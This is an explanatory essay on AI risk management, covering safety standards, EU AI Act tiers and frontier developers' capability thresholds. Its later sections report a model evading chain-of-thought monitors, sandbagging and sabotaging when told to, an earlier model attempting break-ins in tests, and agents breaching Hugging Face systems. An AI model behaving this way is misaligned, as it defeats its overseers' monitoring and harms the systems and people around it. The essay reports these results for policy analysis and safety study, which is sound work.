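Koopman's constraints conflict with this reply only when the company cannot isolate a fault and withdrawing the cars would return people to more dangerous human drivers. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers but handle one kind of intersection badly, the company can avoid those intersections until it fixes the fault and keep the rest of the service running. When the two views do conflict, the expected number of deaths seems the better guide, provided that no group bears a much greater risk than before and that somebody other than the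 company has checked the numbers.

The comparison also assumes that a driverless trip replaces a trip in a human-driven car. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the trip may add to the total risk, even if the taxi is safer than a human driver.

### Marginal risk for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models usually do not replace one particular person or machine, so their developers often consider *marginal risk*, which is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Someone planning a cyberattack already has search engines, textbooks and criminal forums, so a model that only repeats their contents adds little risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and then estimate how AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity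 risks.

The result depends on whether the baseline includes other AI models. When a railway replaces an old line with a safer one, the old line closes and the total risk falls, but competing AI models usually stay in use after a new one is released.

Suppose that, without AI, the chance of a certain catastrophe is 100 in a million per year. A developer may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5%, and each model then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If every release uses its full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is:

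100 × 1.05ⁿ in a million

| Release | Risk before (per million) | Added risk (per million) | Risk after (per million) | Total increase since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.0 | 5.0 | 105.0 | 5% |
| 10th | 155.1 | 7.8 | 162.9 | 63% |
| 20th | 252.7 | 12.6 | 265.3 | 165% |
| 50th | 1,092.1 | 54.6 | 1,146.7 | 1,047% |

The risk is now more than 11 times what it was before AI, even though every developer has followed the rule. The 50th model alone adds more than half of the original risk. An absolute limit, which Koessler and colleagues prefer, would slow the growth. If each release could add at most 5 in a million, the risk after 50 releases could reach 350 in a million. To stop the growth, a regulator would have to fix the baseline at a date before AI and limit the total increase since then.

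The risks from different models do not simply add up, because an attacker may need only one of them. Suppose either of two equally capable models would, on its own, raise the risk from 100 to 200 in a million. If an attacker needs only one, the risk with both available is still 200 in a million. Each developer can then truthfully claim that its model adds no risk as long as the other is available. Both models would pass a test of marginal risk, although together they have doubled the risk. Even the developer that released first could argue that its rival was about to release anyway.

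OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That condition may be easy to meet if the overall risk already includes the risk from the rival's system.

A good argument for counting rivals' models is that if dangerous help is already freely available, withholding another model deprives its users of the benefits and protects nobody. This is most convincing when the existing model has open weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It is less convincing when rivals run their models on their own servers, because they could still add safeguards or restrict access. However, none has much reason to go first, since attackers would move to another model.

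A regulator that can set requirements for all of these companies should therefore leave their models out of the baseline. A single company cannot control its rivals, but it can report both how much its model adds to the present risk and how much it would add if no comparable model existed. In the example of the two equal models, those figures would be 0 and 100 in a million.

Comparing different kinds of harm is even harder. The French principle would let a developer offset one risk against another, for example by arguing that a model's net reduction in cybercrime makes up for some added risk of biological attack. But deaths, financial losses and privacy violations have no common unit, so the developer would first have to decide how to weigh them against each other. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly assess each risk separately and often give no criteria for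 judging the total risk.

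## Safeguards graded by possible harm in products and in law

A maker that relies on ALARP, a numerical limit or a comparison with human drivers still has to decide how reliable each safeguard must be. Engineers and lawmakers usually do this with grades, and a higher grade requires more work. Engineers base the grade on an estimate of the risk, while lawmakers mostly base it on what the product is for.

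### Four levels of reliability

The general standard for electronic safety functions is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, or IEC 61508. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The first column of figures below is for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the second is for functions needed more often or all the time.

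| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

O’Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, explains that the more a safety function has to reduce the risk, the higher its level.

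In the warehouse, the scanners are needed only when the AI detector misses someone, about once a year for the whole fleet, so the first column applies. Suppose the operator wants each worker's risk of death to be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year. With the detector alone, the risk is 1 in 10,000, so the scanners must reduce it by a factor of more than 100, which requires SIL 2.

The scanner's failure rate of 1 in 100 is exactly on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A data sheet from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs assigns that rate to SIL 1, so the scanner just misses the required SIL 2. If it fails in 5% of the cases that the detector misses, as in the earlier example with dust, its effective failure rate is 1 in 20, well inside SIL 1.

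The SIL a device can reach depends on both its failure rate and its *safe failure fraction*, the share of failures that either leave the system safe or are dangerous but detected. If 60 out of 100 scanner failures stop the vehicle, 25 are dangerous but trigger an alarm, and 15 are dangerous and go unnoticed, the safe failure fraction is 85%. According to O'Sullivan's tables, a device with that fraction and little field experience can reach only SIL 1 on its own, even if it fails just 1 time in 500. If a second device is added that can do the job alone, the pair can reach SIL 2.

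### Grading a car that steers itself

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It has four *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the injury would be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The levels do not set precise failure probabilities, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*.

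ISO 26262 combines these classes in a look-up table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, applied this method to a system that keeps a car in its lane. One possible fault is that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. The detailed assessment for NHTSA considers a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, which hits a rigid obstacle beside the road while its driver is not paying attention:

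- The crash could kill, so the severity is S3.
- Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions, so the exposure is E4.
- An inattentive driver could hardly prevent the crash, so the controllability is C3.

The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which means ASIL D. The analysts repeated this for 48 driving situations and gave each fault the highest grade it received in any of them.

| Fault | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver, or a car that does not need constant supervision |
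|---|---|---|
| Steers too little | B | D |
| Steers too much | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D |

The driver's attention doesn't affect the grade when the system steers too much, because the car may leave its lane too quickly for anyone to respond. For the other two faults, the grade depends on whether the driver is watching the road. Brewer and colleagues cite one study in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 km/h, the car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

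The grade reflects the risk and not just the worst outcome, so a fault that could kill may still get a low grade if it is dangerous only in rare situations or if drivers can easily deal with it.

### What a higher grade demands

A higher grade affects the design first. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives software error handling as an example. For ASIL C, ISO 26262 highly recommends that the software keep working with reduced functions. For ASIL D, it also recommends independent parallel systems. Brewer and colleagues describe a design with two controllers, in which the system goes to a safe state if they disagree, for example by handing control back to the driver. If nobody is ready to take over, the system may have to keep steering. A system with three controllers can do this by voting, because two working controllers can overrule a faulty one.

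Testing also becomes more demanding as the grade rises. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists the tests in ISO 26262 by grade. Tests against the requirements are highly recommended for every grade. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause errors to see how the software responds, is recommended for grades A to C and highly recommended for D.

According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the higher ASILs also require a functional safety assessment, and the assessors must be more independent as the ASIL rises. Independence matters because engineers may overlook their own mistakes, especially if they are behind schedule.

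### Why machine learning fits badly

ISO 26262 assumes that people write the software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) assessed whether each of the standard's software requirements still made sense for a component that learns from data. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concluded that some of them cannot apply to such a component.

The difficulty starts with the specification. A programmer can write a rule that the vehicle must stop if an object is less than two metres away, and a reviewer can find the code that carries it out. The detector has no such rules because it learned from examples, and a reviewer can't find what makes it recognise a crouching worker by reading its millions of parameters.

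ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electronics, but a detector that mistakes a worker in a dark coat for a shadow may have no broken part or programming error, because it is doing what it learned to do.

According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), training can make a model better at common situations while it overlooks rare but critical ones. If the model keeps learning after release, its behaviour also moves away from what the engineers tested. ISO/IEC note that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

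ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from road vehicle systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough for the situation. Developers look for conditions that cause these failures, such as low sun or a pedestrian carrying a mirror. They can then improve the system or restrict where it operates.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with AI more directly. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and has separate parts on their architecture and on data. Neither document gives a method for converting a miss rate into an ASIL.

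For other industries, the ISO/IEC technical report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can show that class I meets the existing standards. Class II does not fit those standards directly, but other known methods can provide the missing assurance. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. A trained detector would probably belong to class II or III.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment covers class I software. It covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, a SIL can describe only the hardware that runs the software.

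IEC closed the final vote on the new edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 seems further from publication. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the requirements part as a project, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

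Meanwhile, a maker can leave the AI ungraded and put a conventional safety device around it. This is possible in the warehouse, but the scanner then has to be much better. If an assessor gives the detector no credit, the scanners must deal with all 10,000 steps into a vehicle's path each year, so the hourly figures apply. Suppose the fleet has 20 vehicles that each run for 5,000 hours a year, or 100,000 hours in total. The operator still wants fewer than 0.01 cases a year in which nothing stops the vehicle. If each dangerous scanner failure leads to one such case before somebody repairs it, the limit is:

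0.01 ÷ 100,000 = 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours

Staying below that limit requires SIL 3, whereas SIL 2 was enough when the detector counted.

This solution is harder to use on the road. A warehouse vehicle at 8 km/h can stop in little more than a metre, so a simple scanner can react to anything nearby. A car at 120 km/h needs about 70 metres even when it brakes hard, so it has to recognise distant objects and predict whether they will move into its path, which is what developers use AI for.

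### Four tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns risk tiers to whole systems rather than to individual safety functions. The table combines examples from the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, with the main duty that Bundesnetzagentur lists for each tier.

| Tier | Examples | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Do not sell or use the system |
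| High risk | CV sorting, exam scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Pass a conformity assessment |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in computer games | None, though voluntary codes exist |

The top tier contains nine prohibited practices. Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to the high-risk tier. Besides managing risk under Article 9, providers must control the quality of their data, document the system, keep logs, and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

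A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Software that sorts CVs therefore has to comply eight months before an AI component of a surgical robot, although a failure of the robot could kill someone.

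### Medical devices and a lighter regime

Medical-device classes are closer to engineering grades because they depend on how badly an error could harm the patient. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen the patient's health or make surgery necessary, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must check the manufacturer's assessment.

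The software standard IEC 62304 has a similar scale. Electronic Design summarises the standard's classes as A for no possible injury, B for non-serious injury, and C for serious injury or death. An app that counts hours of sleep would probably be in class A, and software that controls a dose of radiation in class C.

Medical-device law also lets manufacturers weigh a device's benefits against its risks. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, discusses this in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Suppose an opaque model misses 5% of tumours and a transparent one misses 10%. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the opaque model's manufacturer can argue that the benefit of finding more tumours outweighs the risk from opacity. Ebers thinks it is unclear whether the AI Act permits the same argument,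 even though both laws can apply to the device.

Canada's lighter regime, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, applies to public bodies. Before using a system to make or recommend an administrative decision about someone, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system in one of four impact levels, so two systems with the same general purpose can be placed in different levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. However, the department answers the questions itself, and the directive does not cover private companies, such as a bank that uses similar software to refuse a loan.

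### Do legal classes follow the risk?

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act are not truly risk-based. He thinks the classes should rest on evidence, take benefits into account and allow for individual cases, but lawmakers drew up most of the categories in advance. The Act lists the prohibited practices without giving general criteria for an unacceptable risk, though it does give criteria for changing the list of high-risk uses, including whether a use has already caused harm and how much people depend on the result. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the paper, and its members could benefit from narrower classes, so the argument should be checked carefully but not dismissed.

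A CV sorter that wrongly rejects 1 in 100 qualified applicants is in the same tier as one that wrongly rejects 1 in 5. The number of people affected often makes no difference either. A CV sorter that handles 200 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 harms two people, but it is still high-risk. A spam filter is in the lowest tier, even if it has 100 million users and hides one job offer a year for every 10,000 of them, which adds up to 10,000 hidden offers a year.

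A provider can also describe a system's intended use to its own advantage. A company might sell a text-ranking tool for "document management" and say little about job applications, even if it expects customers to rank them with it. The Act also lets the provider of a system with a listed use document why the system is not high-risk. This exception avoids burdening harmless tools, such as one that only corrects the formatting of CVs, but the provider makes the first judgement and saves money if it decides that the system is not high-risk.

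Individual assessment would not eliminate this incentive, because the more a grade depends on estimates, the more room the maker has to choose favourable ones. In the lane-centring example, a carmaker that assumes attentive drivers can reduce the grade for two of the three faults from D to B. Electronic Design notes that ISO 26262 describes a hazard as normally controllable if at least 90% of drivers can "usually" avoid harm, without specifying which drivers or how often "usually" means.

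Defenders of fixed classes can reply that such classes are predictable and easy to apply. A company that plans to build a system for sorting CVs knows the system's class before writing any software, and a regulator can check the class without repeating the company's tests. Whether these advantages justify putting some systems in the wrong class depends on the consequences of those errors.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems. Assessing a system individually costs €50,000 and always gives the right answer, while looking up its class on a list costs €1,000. The list wrongly puts 50 harmless systems in the high-risk tier, where unnecessary safeguards cost €200,000 per system, and leaves 20 dangerous systems out of that tier.

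| | Individual assessment | Fixed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the grade | €50 million | €1 million |
| Unnecessary safeguards | €0 | €10 million |
| Total before harm | €50 million | €11 million |

Fixed classes are cheaper if the 20 missed systems cause less than €39 million of additional harm, an average of €1.95 million each. This seems plausible for tools that sort documents but not for systems that could kill several people. The comparison also favours individual assessment by leaving out the mistakes it would make.

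The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so there is no record of what full compliance costs or how often providers choose the wrong tier. Ebers's criticisms concern the design of the law and do not show how large these errors will be.

Fixed classes are easier to defend as a way to decide who must carry out a detailed assessment than as a measure of risk. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires each provider in the high-risk tier to assess its own system, so a better CV sorter may need fewer additional safeguards than a worse one. Putting a harmless system in that tier wastes some money, but leaving out a dangerous one is worse, because the Act then does not require its provider to assess the risk.

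Lawmakers can correct the lists, but this takes time. The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, did not apply until December 2026.

The four tiers work least well for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the tiers apply only to AI systems and that general-purpose models have their own requirements.

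## Capability thresholds for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model may correct an essay for one user and look for flaws in a bank's software for another, so its purpose is a poor basis for choosing its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards predate such models.

Developers therefore use capability thresholds to grade these models by what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, ties each threshold to a specific ability that could help someone carry out a particular threat.

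At least twelve companies have published a *safety framework*, a document that explains how the company manages the most severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists capability thresholds first among their shared components.

### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI first decides which abilities to track. Each must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement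 currently meet all these conditions.

Because of the measurement condition, OpenAI may not track a severe danger that nobody can test for yet. It keeps a separate research list for such dangers. The list also includes abilities that could undermine its safeguards, such as *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked capability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process on its own.

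For the High threshold, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools of 2021, not against rival models. This avoids the problem with marginal risk described earlier, where each release raises the baseline for the next. Anthropic does something similar for new biological and chemical weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The next step is testing. For example, testers could ask two groups of novices to plan the same laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with older tools, and compare the plans. The testers have to get the best performance they can out of the model, because an attacker will try to do the same. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer.

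The test result determines the safeguards. At the High threshold, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, for biological and cyber abilities, against misuse before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

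Capability levels resemble the safety integrity levels (SILs) that engineers use, but they are less exact. SIL 2 implies a maximum failure rate for a safety function, whereas a capability level such as "High" describes what a model can do and sets no failure rate for the safeguards.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, uses the vocabulary closest to that of product safety. It has separate steps for inherent risk, mitigation, residual risk and deciding whether to accept that risk.

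| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | Two thresholds for weapons, one for each other danger | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
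| Safeguards | A company plan and a more ambitious industry recommendation for each threshold | Before release at High, during development too at Critical | Security measures and limits on deployment |
| Residual risk | Regular reports on the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it | Must be "sufficiently minimized" | Assessment, then a decision on acceptance |
| If rivals do less | No promise to meet the industry recommendations alone | May adjust its requirements | Full protection depends on others doing the same |

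The companies do not track the same dangers. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company says its usage policy covers risks outside the scaling policy. Even for the same danger, the thresholds can differ widely. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated when the pace of progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. An advance that used to take a year would have to take about six months to meet Anthropic's test and about ten weeks to meet OpenAI's.

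Doubling the rate of progress is also a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so together they give:

3 × 3 = 9 times in a normal year

9 × 9 = 81 times in a year at double the rate

The safeguards also differ in form. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include AI filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. The matching industry recommendation is that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

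Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined safety levels with specific lists of controls. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to ask for an argument. This allows for better safeguards, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

All three companies accept that some risk will remain. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

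Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a qualitative case on misalignment, divided into eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can therefore challenge a particular claim, although they may still disagree about how low that harm must be.

### When rivals do not follow

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended the company's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued development with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

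Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then contain it at least as well as they do.

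This leaves out the case that probably worries people most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations but does not promise one. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic must also report when it considers the absolute risk from its models significant, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's.

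thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends the change with reservations, because it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Both points are fair. A promise that fails under pressure offers little protection, but the old one at least gave employees and the public a fixed standard to hold the company to.

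OpenAI's equivalent is the "may adjust" clause discussed earlier, which drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The clause is shorter than Anthropic's rules but leaves more of the original requirements in place until OpenAI decides to use it.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that defenders do not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

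OpenAI was already being more careful because AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its systems more secure.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level after early tests. Before it had a firm result, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

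OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

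Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

The safeguards had to cover attackers who use Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to stay within its instructions, and compared it with Sol.

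| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems during very hard tasks | 56% | 0% |

The second test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, which include classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI also limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow.

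OpenAI judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes remaining problems. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes complete acts of sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. They still matter because monitoring is the backup if training fails to make the model behave well.

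Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. The 0% result on the break-in test therefore does not rule out such behaviour elsewhere.

The threshold clearly led OpenAI to delay training runs, tighten security and restrict access, partly before it was sure of the rating. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI describes pausing only parts of the work and continuing smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so outsiders cannot tell when the rule began to apply.

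Neither September announcement estimates how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. Astra refuses far more often than Sol did, but the announcements don't explain why a 91.5% refusal rate, together with the other safeguards, is enough.

### A threshold that is hard to locate

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

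Anthropic then revised the threshold's definition. A company now meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic added that the second condition is not met if AI speeds up research but the overall pace stays constant, for example because other sources of progress are slowing down. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

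A company can put off reaching a capability threshold indefinitely by redefining it as the company approaches it, but in this case Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

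At this level, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme are.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary demonstrations of principles he wants Congress to put into law.

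### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets rules for how developers make such decisions. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with *systemic risk*, which are broadly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it.

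For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable *risk tiers* based on a model's capabilities. The tiers may also reflect how the model tends to behave, or estimates of the risk. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use another acceptance criterion. In either case, it must explain how it will decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as the next warning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, so after Astra it no longer meets this requirement on its own. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in the EU and California, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

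The developer must also leave a *safety margin* for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once the model can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks, and better tools raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points after release. With a 15-point margin, the developer must have the safeguards in place once the model can complete 35% of the tasks.

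Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a margin of this kind. It set a buffer of six times the *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer needed to be. The Code also sets no figure and calls for a margin appropriate to the risk.

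The developer may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. This rule is stricter than a promise to consider a pause, but the developer still chooses the criterion for acceptable risk, as providers of high-risk systems do under Article 9.

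California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. It is not yet clear what counts as a violation, but a developer whose framework says "we may consider pausing" would be hard to fine for continuing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would create public hazard levels modelled on nuclear and biosafety categories. Biological laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own containment rules, and work with the Ebola virus normally requires level 4 in any laboratory. A public scale for AI could prevent two companies from setting very different thresholds for the same ability, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for automated research. It would need more frequent updates than a list of viruses, because a model can gain abilities from new tools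 after it has been graded.

### How much the frameworks promise

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

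Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
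| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median just by copying its competitors. Even then, its lowest score would be for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes deciding how much risk to tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

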